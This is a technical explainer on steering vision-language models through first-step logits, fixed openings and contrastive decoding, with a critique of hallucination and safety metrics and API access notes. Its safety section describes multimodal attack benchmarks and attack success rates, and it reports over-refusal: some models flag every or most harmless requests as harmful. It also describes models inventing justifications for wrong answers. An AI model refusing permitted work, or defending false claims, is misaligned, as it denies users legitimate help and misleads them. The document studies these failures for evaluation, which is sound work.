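# Steering a vision-language model's response through its first output token

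## How the first output token shapes a response

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and answers in text. It generates the answer one token at a time, where each token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. The first output token comes right after the image and the prompt. Several research groups have tried to make these models more faithful to the image, or harder to misuse, by intervening only at this first step, without changing the model's weights. Whether this can work depends on what the model has computed by then and how much the first token affects the rest of the answer.

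### One pass over the image and the prompt

Most vision-language models have three parts. LLaVA, an open model from 2023, is a simple example, and many later experiments use its successor, LLaVA-1.5. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes LLaVA's parts: an image encoder called CLIP, which turns the picture into a grid of vectors (lists of numbers); a projection matrix, which converts each vector to the size the language model uses for words; and the language model itself, Vicuna. Each converted vector represents a patch of the image, and Vicuna processes it as an item in its input, as it does a word.

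Newer models use the same design. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes Qwen2.5-VL's patch vectors as going into the context "like the embedding of any other token". The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same three modules, with a small network that merges each two-by-two block of visual features into one visual token. Qwen3-VL also injects visual features into several layers further up the language model.

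The language model receives one long sequence. In the usual order, described in *The Hidden Life of Tokens* (2025), a system message comes first if there is one, followed by the visual tokens and then the user's question. The model processes the whole sequence in a single pass, and an output layer then gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. LLaVA's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, *The First to Know*, 2024), so the pass produces 32,000 logits. The logits that produce the first output token are called the first-step logits.

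A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results add up to one:

p(i) = e^(logit(i) / T) / Σ e^(logit(k) / T), summed over every token k

T is the temperature, which the user or developer sets. Low values concentrate probability on the top token, and high values spread it out. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. At T = 1, a token whose logit is 0.4 higher than another's is about 1.5 times as probable, regardless of the other tokens' logits.

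Suppose a photograph shows a kitchen counter with a kettle and a chopping board but no knife, and the question is "Is there a knife on the counter?" To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the vocabulary has only four tokens.

| First token (invented) | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2.0 | 51% | 67% |
| No | 1.6 | 34% | 30% |
| The | 0.5 | 11% | 3% |
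| A | −1.0 | 3% | under 1% |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "Yes". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so at T = 1 about one response in three would open with "No". In practice, developers usually remove the less probable tokens before sampling. *DoubtLess* (Luo and Chen, 2026) gives the two common rules: top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. From here on, "standard decoding" means greedy decoding or sampling from the model's own distribution, with no further intervention.

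After choosing the first token, the model appends it to its context, computes new logits for the next position, and picks another token. It repeats this until it produces a special end token or reaches a length limit (*From Pixels to Prompts*, 2026). Engineers call this autoregressive generation.

### Why the first step differs from the rest

Written as a formula, the probability of a whole response is a product with one factor per token:

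p(response) = p(y₁ | image, prompt) × p(y₂ | image, prompt, y₁) × p(y₃ | image, prompt, y₁, y₂) × …

The bar means "given". Every factor after the first is conditioned on y₁, while the first is conditioned on none of the model's own text.

Suppose that, in the invented counter example, greedy decoding picks "Yes" because its logit is 0.4 higher than that of "No". At the second step the model's input is the photograph, the question and the word "Yes", and the most probable continuation is something like "Yes, there is a knife lying next to the chopping board." Had "No" come first, the same model, given the same photograph, might have produced "No, the counter holds only a kettle and a chopping board." The "Yes" response contains an object hallucination, meaning that it names an object not in the image. The likely source is the language prior, the model's tendency to predict words from text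 patterns instead of from the image, since chopping boards and knives often appear together in writing.

Something similar happens in real systems, though the clearest measurements come from text-only questions. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 and ChatGPT 1,500 hard yes/no questions, such as whether a given number is prime. The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.67% of GPT-4's answers and 98.40% of ChatGPT's. Most of the answers were wrong, and every wrong answer came with a justification. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and gave 13 × 745 as its factorization, but in a separate session it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor. When asked about their false supporting claims separately, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own and ChatGPT rejected 67%.

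Zhang and colleagues explain this in two steps. First, the model has to produce an opening "Yes" or "No" in a single pass, which is too little computation for a problem like primality. Second, that token stays in the context, and the rest of the response has to be consistent with it to be coherent. When they added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, error rates fell steeply, to 10% or less on the primes. This result fits the explanation but doesn't fully isolate the effect of the first token, because the added sentence changes the prompt, the opening word, and the number of steps the model has to compute with.

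A cleaner test keeps the prompt fixed and changes only the first token. Wang and Zhou (2024) did this in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting* with PaLM-2 Large, a text-only Google model from 2023. They forced each of the ten most probable first tokens and decoded greedily from there. When asked whether Nicolas Cage was born in an even or odd year, the model answered odd under ordinary greedy decoding. Starting from a lower-ranked token, it wrote "1964, an even year", which is correct. Branching at the first token also produced more varied responses than branching later, when the text already written constrained what followed. On one arithmetic problem, for example, a response that had opened with an incorrect "5" rarely recovered.

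Changing the first token can change the response without improving it. On the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, plain greedy decoding got 44% right. Generating ten responses from ten different first tokens and keeping the one to which the model assigned the highest probability got 37%. Accuracy rose to 72% only when Wang and Zhou kept the response in which the model was most confident of its final answer. Forcing different first tokens produced the alternative responses, but the improvement depended on the rule for choosing among them. Any method that changes the first token needs a comparable basis for expecting the change to help.

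A response can also change course after the first token. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, took responses from GPT-3.5, another text-only model, and resampled the continuation at each token to see where the final answer changed. In one question about an actress, the correct name remained the most likely answer until the 34th token, after which the model almost always gave a wrong one. They found similar shifts at punctuation marks and other unexpected places. An intervention confined to the first token cannot correct an error that begins at one of these later points.

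There is less direct evidence on this point for vision-language models. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) reports that the model's probability often drops noticeably at the first token of a sentence, and attributes this to that token's role in determining the sentence's structure. In *MM-Snowball*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied how errors build up over six-turn dialogues about an image. Accuracy collapsed in the middle turns, after a user had introduced a false premise, then recovered noticeably in the sixth, when the user asked the model to look closely at the image again. This pattern occurs across turns rather than within one answer, so it applies to the first token only by analogy. It does suggest that earlier text outweighs the image, but that the model can still use the image. A wrong first word makes a wrong explanation likely,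 but the model can still correct itself, as Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 do in a small number of cases.

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. As Luo and Chen describe, the output begins with a marker that opens the thinking, so the first output token does not commit the model to an answer, which happens much later. Each step of the thinking also has its own opening token, and *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) found that in two small text-only reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, these tokens closely tracked the kind of reasoning that followed. But for a reasoning model, "the first token" in the sense used here would have to mean the first token of the answer proper, which comes after pages of the model's own text.

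### The token and the distribution behind it

The first token of a response to a yes/no question gives the answer, but for an open request such as "Describe this image", it usually gives no information. *First Logit Boosting* (Ha, Baek and So, 2026) lists the 20 tokens with the highest first-step logits for a caption, and they include ordinary sentence openers like "The", "In" and "A". If a model begins many captions with "The", that word alone reveals almost nothing about the image.

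Greedy decoding outputs only the token with the highest logit, but the model also computes logits for the other 31,999 tokens. In a second invented example, the model captions two photographs, one of a dog on a sofa and one of a cat on a sofa, and starts both captions with "The". At that first position, the dog photograph gives "dog" a logit of 1.2 and "cat" a logit of −0.5, and the cat photograph gives the reverse. Neither word is likely to be chosen, because English captions rarely start with a bare noun. The first output token is therefore the same for both photographs, but anyone who reads the full list of logits can see the difference between them.

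Zhao and colleagues found that the first-step logits of several 2023 models contained information about whether a question was answerable or harmful, even when the first token was a word like "the". Ha and colleagues show an example image for which the words for objects in the image generally have higher first-step logits than the words for objects the model later hallucinated.

A better first token can also rank just below the one the model chooses. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes a mathematics problem on which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small text-only model from 2024, began its solution with "The" and later left out the fact that the problem ran over 24 weeks. The logits ranked "Each" second or third. When the researchers reduced the model's general preference for frequent words, "Each" moved to first place and the solution included the 24 weeks. The paper presents this as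 an illustration, not as proof of causation. Still, the example shows why logits are useful even to someone who cares only about the final text, since they give the ranking of the alternative tokens and the gaps between their scores.

### Reading, replacing, re-weighting and reusing the first step

Methods that steer through the first output token do one or more of four things with it.

A researcher can train a linear probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict from the first-step logits whether, for example, the question can be answered from the image. Reading the logits this way can reveal a problem before the model generates any text, but it doesn't change the response unless something else acts on the result.

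Software can replace the first token with a fixed opening, which the model then continues. When their probe flagged a request as harmful, Zhao and colleagues inserted "Sorry, answering your question will generate harmful content, because" and let the model finish the sentence. This guarantees the opening words and makes some continuations far more likely, but the model still generates everything after "because".

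**Shifting the odds among first tokens.** These methods alter the logits but still let the model pick the token. The best known is contrastive decoding, which subtracts the logits that the same model gives for a degraded input, on the assumption that preferences that persist without a clear image come from the language prior. Suppose that with the kitchen photograph blurred beyond recognition, "Yes" scores 2.4 and "No" scores 1.0. One common version doubles the original logits and subtracts the blurred ones. "Yes" gets 2 × 2.0 − 2.4 = 1.6 and "No" gets 2 × 1.6 − 1.0 = 2.2, so the answer changes to "No". Many of these methods add a plausibility constraint, which discards any token whose original probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. With the fraction at one tenth, the constraint keeps "The" in the first table and discards "A". Shifting the odds can change the answer when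 the original logits are close, but it cannot supply visual information that those logits lack, and under the constraint it cannot promote a token that the model originally gave a very low probability.

**Carrying the first-step signal into later steps.** The image's influence tends to fade as the response grows, so Ha and colleagues store the first-step logits and add a fraction of them to the logits at later steps. The fraction rises towards 0.3. At 0.3, the stored gap of 1.7 between "dog" and "cat" for the dog on the sofa would add about 0.5 to the gap at a later step, multiplying the odds of "dog" over "cat" by roughly 1.7. This can preserve the influence of early visual evidence throughout a long caption. However, the stored logits do not change as the caption moves from the sofa to the window behind it, and they repeat any mistake the model made at the first step. They also have no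 effect on a one-word answer, which ends before they are added.

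## Measures of faithfulness, hallucination and safety

Researchers usually test a steering method by having the model describe an image and counting the objects it gets wrong, or by asking it questions with known answers. Safety tests count how often the model complies with requests it should refuse. Nearly all of these scores can improve because the model writes less, answers "No" more often, or refuses more requests, even if it uses the image no better.

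### Counting objects in captions

CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, is the oldest of these measures and still a standard one. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, defined two versions:

- CHAIR per object = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned
- CHAIR per caption = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

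Papers write the two CHAIR scores as CHAIRi (for "instance") and CHAIRs (for "sentence"). In 2018, captions were single sentences of about nine words. Captions now often run to a paragraph, and CHAIRs applies to the whole paragraph rather than to each sentence.

The scoring software makes plural words singular and looks them up in a synonym list, which maps, for example, "player" to "person". It counts only the 80 object types labeled in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. An object counts as present if it appears in COCO's labels or in the image's human-written captions. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using only one of these sources produced false alarms. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) nevertheless describes the ground truth as the labels alone and expands the acronym incorrectly.

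AMBER is a newer benchmark with 1,004 images and annotations for 337 object types. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, score each description with four numbers and average each over all the descriptions:

- CHAIR = 1 − (mentioned objects that are in the image / all objects mentioned)
- Cover = mentioned objects that are in the image / all annotated objects in the image
- Hal = 1 if CHAIR is above zero, otherwise 0
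- Cog = mentioned objects on a list of likely hallucinations / all objects mentioned

Annotators write the list for Cog separately for each image. It contains objects that are absent but that a model might easily imagine there.

In an invented example, a photograph shows a kitchen with a counter, a white kettle, a chopping board, one bowl, a cup, a bottle, a sink and a window. The list of likely hallucinations is knife, fork and person. The model writes, "The counter holds a red kettle, a chopping board with a knife on it, and two bowls beside the sink, under a clock."

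| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CHAIR per object, COCO types | knife and clock, out of knife, bowl, sink and clock | 2/4 = 50% |
| CHAIR per caption | the only caption has a hallucinated object | 1/1 = 100% |
| AMBER CHAIR | knife and clock, out of seven objects mentioned | 2/7 = 29% |
| Cover | five of the eight objects in the image | 5/8 = 63% |
| Hal | CHAIR is above zero | 100% |
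| Cog | knife, out of seven objects mentioned | 1/7 = 14% |

The two per-object scores differ because COCO has no labels for counters, kettles or chopping boards. None of the six scores would change if the kettle were actually white or there were only one bowl. If the model had stopped after "The counter holds a red kettle", CHAIR, Hal and Cog would all be zero, and only Cover, which would fall to 25%, would reflect the objects left out.

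Later papers sometimes describe these measures loosely. Ha and colleagues describe Cover as the share of generated objects that are real, and Cog as the share of hallucinated objects that a person would find plausible. On the invented caption, those definitions would give a Cover of 71% and a Cog of 50%, instead of 63% and 14%. Their reported numbers still appear to follow AMBER's formulas, because they give LLaVA-1.5 (2023) without any intervention a CHAIR of 11.5% and a Cover of 50.1%, which would have to add up to 100% under their wording.

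Scores can also be averaged in more than one way. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) pools objects across all captions before computing CHAIR per object, while AMBER scores each response and then averages the scores. Suppose one caption has one wrong object out of two and another has none wrong out of eight. Pooling the objects gives 10%, but averaging the two captions' scores gives 25%. A method that mostly affects short captions will therefore look different under the two calculations.

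Longer descriptions usually contain more hallucinations. When Wang and colleagues cut responses off at different lengths, both Cover (how much of the image a response covers) and Hal (the share of responses with at least one hallucination) rose with length. In their 2023 results, GPT-4V had a lower CHAIR, the error rate per object, than Qwen-VL (4.6% against 5.5%) and covered far more of the image (67.1% against 49.4%), but more of its responses contained at least one hallucination (30.7% against 23.6%). Which model is more faithful therefore depends on whether a reader cares about the error rate per object or about getting a description with no errors.

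The word matching also makes mistakes. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the software may count the "water" in "water bottle" as a hallucinated object. AMBER tests colours, numbers, actions and contact between objects only through yes/no questions, so its caption scores don't cover them.

### Yes/no questions about objects

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) asks a model questions like "Is there a knife in the image?", which avoids the need to parse captions. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) used 500 COCO images with six questions each, half about objects that are present and half about objects that are absent. They chose the absent objects at random (the random split), from the most common objects in the dataset (the popular split), or from objects that often appear alongside those in the picture (the adversarial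 split). InstructBLIP (2023) scored 88.7%, 81.4% and 74.4% accuracy on these splits, respectively, so a POPE score is hard to interpret unless the paper names the split.

Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly. F1 combines precision, the share of "Yes" answers that are correct, with recall, the share of present objects for which the model says "Yes":

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

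Li and colleagues' short description of precision and recall differs from these standard definitions, but their results fit them. For the invented kitchen, suppose we ask the model about the bowl, cup and sink, which are there, and a knife, fork and spoon, which aren't. The model says "Yes" to the first four and "No" to the rest. Accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. Precision is 3/4 and recall is 1, so F1 is 86%.

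A model that always answers "Yes" gets 50% accuracy and an F1 of 66.7%, while one that always answers "No" gets the same accuracy but an F1 of zero. MultiModal-GPT (2023) answered "Yes" to every question on the popular split.

AMBER scores its yes/no questions with "No" as the positive class, so a model that always answers "Yes" gets an F1 of zero. The correct answer to all of its questions about whether an object exists is "No", so a model that always answers "No" would get a perfect score on that part. F1 scores from POPE and AMBER are not comparable.

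Li and colleagues argue that POPE is more stable than CHAIR. Across four wordings of each prompt, LLaVA's F1 on POPE had a standard deviation of 0.78 points, compared with 3.22 for its per-object CHAIR score. But LLaVA answered "Yes" to over 95% of the questions under the standard wording, and its F1 stayed between 66.67 and 68.65 under all four, close to what a model gets by always answering "Yes". A score that stays near that value varies little even if the test is unstable, so this is weaker evidence than it looks.

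POPE is the most direct test of first-token steering because the first token is usually the answer. For the same reason, a method can easily raise accuracy on POPE without improving the model's use of the image. Adding a constant to the logit of "No", for example, would probably do this for a model that answers "Yes" too often. Li and colleagues report the percentage of "Yes" answers next to accuracy, which helps to identify such gains.

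POPE is still used in several versions. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the 3,000 questions of the popular split, while *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a version with 27,000 questions over three image datasets. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) adds a similar test on another dataset, Pascal VOC, with one present and three absent objects per image, so always answering "No" would get 75% accuracy.

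### Scores from a model judge

MMHal-Bench has 96 open questions, including ones about colour, counting, position and text in the image. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) wrote them for *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* and chose them to make a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA hallucinate. The original judge, GPT-4, rates each answer on a scale that goes up to 6. It doesn't receive the image, only a list of the image's contents, the question, a human-written answer and the model's answer. For example, if neither the list nor the human answer gives a kettle's colour, the judge can't tell that "red" is wrong. Sun and colleagues report that GPT-4's judgements of whether answers from two models contained a hallucination matched people's in 94% of cases.

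The rating combines truthfulness with informativeness. An informative answer with good analysis and no hallucination gets 6, and an uninformative answer with no hallucination gets 3. Under the judge's instructions, expressing uncertainty is not a hallucination. So a model that replied "I can't tell from this image" to all 96 questions should average about 3, which is higher than the 2.53 averaged by LLaVA-RLHF 13B, the best of the 11 models in the 2023 results. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive answers can score well.

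The average score can also rise without a drop in hallucinations. Their reinforcement learning raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 1.76 to 2.05, while the share of answers with hallucinations went from 67% to 68%. Papers should therefore report both numbers. They should also name the judge. Ha and colleagues used GPT-4V, which accepts images, so their 2026 scores are not directly comparable with the 2023 ones.

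### Attacks, refusals and questions without an answer

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that succeed. Zhao and colleagues count a success when the model follows the prompt without recognizing the problem in it. Unsafe-response rate is the share of responses that contain harmful content, as judged by a person or a model. The two rates can differ because a model may comply with an attack but write something too vague to be harmful. A model may also open with "Sorry" and then give the instructions, and a scorer that only looks for refusal phrases would count that response as safe.

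Both rates are zero for a model that refuses everything, so a test also needs harmless requests. The share of harmless requests that the model refuses is its over-refusal rate. MM-SafetyBench, a set of attacks that combine text with images, has 1,680 harmful questions in 13 scenarios and no harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues first tried adding ordinary questions from other benchmarks, but these differed so much from the attacks that telling them apart was too easy. They then used the benchmark's own procedure to make 1,800 harmless questions with images in the same style. (Even so, an image encoder alone could separate the two groups well, which suggests that some differences remained.)

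A low attack success rate can be misleading. When asked whether answering a request would generate harmful content, InstructBLIP (2023) had an attack success rate of 0% but an accuracy of only 47.55%. The test set had 1,550 harmful and 1,710 harmless requests, so this is the accuracy of a model that calls every request harmful, as InstructBLIP did. With the same kind of prompt, LLaVA-1.5 13B (2023) had an attack success rate of only 7.14%, but its accuracy of 58.71% implies that it also flagged over 70% of the harmless requests.

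Tests with unanswerable questions need the same control. VizWiz pairs photographs taken by blind people with their spoken questions, and some of the photographs don't contain enough detail to answer the question. A model that always declines handles every unanswerable question correctly but answers none of the others.

A model that calls every question answerable can also score well. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on VizWiz, one model called essentially every question unanswerable and got 32% right, so about 68% of the questions are answerable. Calling them all answerable would then give an accuracy of 68% and, with "answerable" as the positive class, an F1 of about 81%. Given the original questions with no hint that some were unanswerable, LLaVA-1.5 13B got an F1 of 80.83%, about the same as calling every question answerable without looking at the image.

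MAD-Bench tests models with deceptive questions, such as "What are the three cats doing?" about a picture of two cats. It contains 850 of these and no ordinary questions, so a model that always replied "the question is inconsistent with the image" would get a perfect score. The original set was not yet public, so Zhao and colleagues tested models on a reconstruction. They generated 1,000 deceptive questions by the same procedure and added 1,000 normal ones. InstructBLIP, which had called every request harmful in the safety test, failed to recognize any deceptive question when asked directly and got 50% accuracy.

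### Scoring the first token or the full text

There are two ways to score a yes/no answer. First-token scoring compares the logits or probabilities of particular tokens, usually "Yes" and "No", at the first step. Text scoring has the model write its response, then searches the response for an answer or gives it to a judge.

Suppose the first-step probabilities are 60% for "The", 15% for "Yes" and 10% for "No". First-token scoring gives "Yes" because it ignores "The". Greedy decoding picks "The" and may continue "The counter holds a kettle and a chopping board, but no knife." Scoring that text gives "No". Simple text matching can also fail because, as Li and colleagues point out, some responses contain neither "Yes" nor "No".

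Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy from the model's text and AUC from the logits of tokens such as "No", and their results show that the two can differ widely. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen example of one class scores higher than a randomly chosen example of the other, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. When the researchers asked LLaVA-1.5 7B directly whether questions were deceptive, its AUC was 91.25% but its accuracy was only 59.11%. The 13B version had nearly the same AUC, 90.81%, but an accuracy of 84.28%.

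A bias towards one answer probably explains the difference. The 7B model accepted 81.56% of the deceptive questions as sound. If the token for "sound" is usually much more probable than the alternative, a deceptive question can narrow the gap without changing the answer. AUC can detect the narrower gap, but the user still gets the wrong answer. A good first-token score therefore shows that the information is available, but checking whether the model used it requires the generated text. These numbers are for whole test sets, though, so they don't show how often the two methods disagree on individual questions.

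Li and colleagues also compared short answers with captions. When asked about objects they had mentioned in their captions, InstructBLIP answered "Yes" for all 664 and MiniGPT-4 (2023) for 961 of 1,034. Sun and colleagues, however, found that yes/no results sometimes disagreed with a model's detailed descriptions. POPE is therefore not a substitute for checking longer text, even though these two models' answers agreed well with their captions.

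The distinction matters most for methods that insert a fixed opening. If software writes "Sorry" at the start of every flagged response, first-token scoring will count each one as a refusal, and evaluators can tell whether the model actually refused only from the words that follow.

### A fair comparison with standard decoding

Small differences in set-up can change hallucination scores as much as a steering method does. In Li and colleagues' tests of mPLUG-Owl (2023), 25.4% of captions contained a hallucinated object when the prompt was "Generate a short caption of the image". The share rose to 76.8% with "Provide a brief description of the given image", and the average length rose from 36 to 99 words.

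Baselines for the same model also vary between papers. On AMBER, Wang and colleagues report a CHAIR of 7.8% for LLaVA-1.5 7B, using the prompt "Describe this image." and the developers' generation settings. Ha and colleagues report 11.5%, using "Please describe this image in detail." and random sampling. This 3.7-point gap is more than twice the improvement Ha and colleagues measured for VCD, a contrastive decoding method, which lowered CHAIR from 11.5% to 9.9%. A comparison is therefore only fair if the steered and unsteered models are tested in the same experiment, with the same prompt, decoding rule, temperature and length limit.

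Papers that use CHAIR often share some of these settings. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) uses 500 COCO images and a limit of 512 new tokens, with both greedy decoding and beam search, which keeps several partial responses at each step. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) uses the same limit and the prompt "Please help me describe the image in detail." Matching these settings makes results easier to compare, but it doesn't make up for a missing baseline.

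Sampling produces different text on each run, so a comparison needs several runs. Over three runs on COCO, Ha and colleagues found that 57.5% ± 2.2 points of LLaVA-1.5's captions contained a hallucinated object. With VCD, the rate was 57.0%, a difference well within that spread. Greedy decoding should give the same caption each time, but the choice of images still adds uncertainty. With 500 images and a rate near 57%, the standard error is about 2.2 points.

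The results should also include object coverage (Cover) and response length. Ha and colleagues report both, and their captions averaged 78.6 words with their method and 79.6 without it. If a method lowers CHAIR while Cover and length stay about the same, shorter captions are unlikely to explain the drop. If Cover falls too, the model may simply be naming fewer objects.

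## Where to intervene in the decoding loop

Methods can read, replace, re-weight or reuse the first step, each at a different point in the decoding loop. The pseudocode below shows all four, though most methods use only one or two.

```
context  = chat_template(image, prompt)
response = []

repeat:
    step = length(response) + 1
    logits, hidden_states = model(context + response)

    if step == 1:
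        flagged = probe(logits or hidden_states)    # READ
        saved = copy(logits)                        # REUSE: store
        if flagged:
            response = fixed_opening                # REPLACE
            go back to "repeat"
        logits = adjust(logits)                     # RE-WEIGHT
    else:
        logits = logits + weight(step) * saved      # REUSE: apply

    token = select(logits)
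    append token to response
    stop at the end token or the length limit
```

The probe runs after the first forward pass (one run of the model over its input). Re-weighting happens between that pass and `select`. Replacement inserts words directly into the response. Reuse copies the logits at step 1 but affects decoding only at later steps.

A developer who wants the same opening on every response can add it before the first pass, which saves one pass. But the first logits the model then produces come after the opening, so they aren't first-step logits in the sense used here, and a probe trained on first-step logits may not work on them.

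### What each kind of access allows

Anyone who runs an open model can change every line of this loop, but developers who call a closed model over the internet can change only what the provider allows.

| Access | What it allows | Available in late 2026 from |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Changing the prompt, checking the finished response | Open models, OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Fixed opening | Replacing the first token | Open models, Claude models older than 4.6 |
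| Log-probabilities of the top tokens | Seeing how close the leading tokens were | Open models, some OpenAI models with reasoning off |
| Logit bias | Adding a preset amount to chosen tokens | Open models, some OpenAI models |
| Full logits | Probes on the whole vocabulary, contrastive decoding, reuse | Open models |
| Hidden states | Probes on the model's internal vectors | Open models |

A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a token's probability. At T = 1, the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. In the invented kitchen example, "Yes" has a log-probability of −0.66 and "No" has −1.06, a difference of 0.4, the same as between their logits. A short list of top tokens is therefore enough to show whether a yes/no answer was close. A probe like the one Zhao and colleagues trained needs more than that, because it uses the logits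 of the whole vocabulary. A short list also wouldn't show the difference between the dog and cat photographs if neither word were on it.

Logit bias is cruder than contrastive decoding because the developer chooses the amount before the model processes the image. The same bias towards "No" therefore applies whether or not the image shows a knife on the counter.

### Software for open models

Transformers, Hugging Face's open-source library, is the simplest place to try these methods. According to Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation* for version 5.9.0, the library's `generate` function can return the model's unprocessed logits for each step with `output_logits=True`, and the first entry holds the first-step logits. With `output_scores=True`, it returns the processed scores for each step. The difference matters for a probe because top-k sampling with k = 50 leaves useful processed scores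 for only 50 of LLaVA's 32,000 tokens. The function can also return hidden states for every step.

To change the logits, a developer writes a logits processor, a function that takes the tokens so far and the scores for the next token, and returns new scores. It can suppress a token by setting its score to minus infinity, or force a token by doing this to all the others. The function doesn't receive the image, so a processor for contrastive decoding has to keep the degraded image and run the second pass itself.

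Transformers also has a built-in setting, `forced_bos_token_id`, for forcing the first generated token. In one of Hugging Face's examples, a small translation model turns "I love cats" into "Ich liebe Kitty", but returns an empty translation when the setting forces the end token first. Hugging Face says the setting is for encoder-decoder models, which write their output as a separate sequence. LLaVA and similar models continue the sequence that already holds the prompt, so the setting may have no effect on them, and a custom processor is safer.

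vLLM is an open-source program that serves a model to many users at once. According to vLLM's *Custom Logits Processors*, as of 23 November 2026, developers can load their own processors only when the program starts, but each request can switch a processor on and pass it settings. An older version of vLLM's documentation also lists logit bias among the built-in processors. The interface may still change.

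A vLLM logits processor handles a whole batch of requests. vLLM reorders the rows of logits at every step, and a request can have several rows during speculative decoding, so a processor can't identify a request's first step by counting its own calls. The prompt length and total length that vLLM provides for each request, along with the position of each row, are more reliable.

In either program, a developer can add a fixed opening without a processor. The developer formats the conversation, appends the opening after the marker that starts the model's turn, and leaves out the marker that would end it. The model then continues from the last word. A processor can also force the same tokens one by one. Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for serving models, has an example processor that forces a given sequence, using a counter to track its position. According to NVIDIA's *dynamo.logits_processing*, the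 processor then forces the end token, so a developer would have to remove that step before using it for an opening.

### Closed services in late 2026

OpenAI's older developer interface still has settings to read and shift token probabilities. As of 4 October 2026, OpenAI's *Create chat completion* lists `top_logprobs`, which returns up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, and `logit_bias`, which adds a value between −100 and 100 to the logits of chosen tokens before sampling. A bias of 1 multiplies a token's odds against any unbiased token by about 2.7 at T = 1, while −100 should ban it. Support varies by model, and reasoning models no longer support some of these settings.

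As of 25 November 2026, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* told developers to remove log-probabilities, temperature and top-p from requests unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra, the flagship, and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that setting. GPT-6.1 Terra does, and it accepts images, so it is one of the few current OpenAI models that could let a developer read the first token's log-probabilities. The instructions don't mention `logit_bias`, so developers need to test it on each model.

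A model may accept a logit bias but not a request for log-probabilities, as a user reported of gpt-5-chat-latest in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*. (OpenAI had announced 23 July 2026 as that model's shutdown date.) An unsupported setting may produce an error. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quoted the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" and suspected that the service sometimes accepts temperature and top-p but ignores them. One can check whether a logit bias is being ignored by setting a common token's bias to −100 and seeing whether the token disappears from the output.

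OpenAI's settings also can't limit a bias to the first step. For a yes/no question, the developer can get around this by requesting a single token, so that the bias affects no later step. For a caption, a second request without the bias would have to continue from the chosen first token, but OpenAI lists no setting for continuing a partly written response. Its "Predicted Output" setting accepts text from the developer but uses it only to speed up generation when the model's own text matches.

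Anthropic's older Claude models let developers write the start of a response, which the company calls prefill. In an example from Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the request ends with "The best answer is (" and the model continues from the bracket. Claude 4.6 and later models don't support prefill, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), release notes from Agno, a company that makes software for AI agents. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) date to 9 November, returns an error if a request includes prefill. As of 4 December 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* recommends instructions in the system prompt instead. Such instructions can make a particular opening more likely but can't guarantee it.

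If a newer Claude model refuses partway through a response, Anthropic can issue a token that lets a developer send the partial text to another model, even one that otherwise rejects prefill. The text must come from the interrupted response, so the developer can't choose the opening. As of 29 November 2026, Anthropic's list of request settings included neither log-probabilities nor logit bias.

Of the Claude models on that list, only Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 predate version 4.6. Anthropic scheduled Sonnet 4.5's retirement for 30 November 2026 and Opus 4.5's for 22 January 2027. An experiment that depends on prefill may soon be impossible to repeat on the same model.

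### Common errors and how to spot them

A chat template adds the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. If the template is wrong and omits the marker that starts the model's turn, the model may extend the user's question or generate the missing marker as its first token. Printing the ten most probable first tokens usually reveals this, because the list contains role names or stray punctuation instead of words like "The" and "Yes". When the response starts with a fixed opening, the usual mistake is to leave the end-of-turn marker after it. The model then treats the opening as a finished message and may repeat it, start over or return nothing.

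Software between the developer and the model can cause the same problem. Since version 2.5.14, released in April 2026, Agno automatically adds a user message when a request to a newer Claude model ends with a partly written response. This prevents an error, but the model then answers the new message instead of continuing the opening. A researcher who saw only the successful response could conclude that the opening had little effect.

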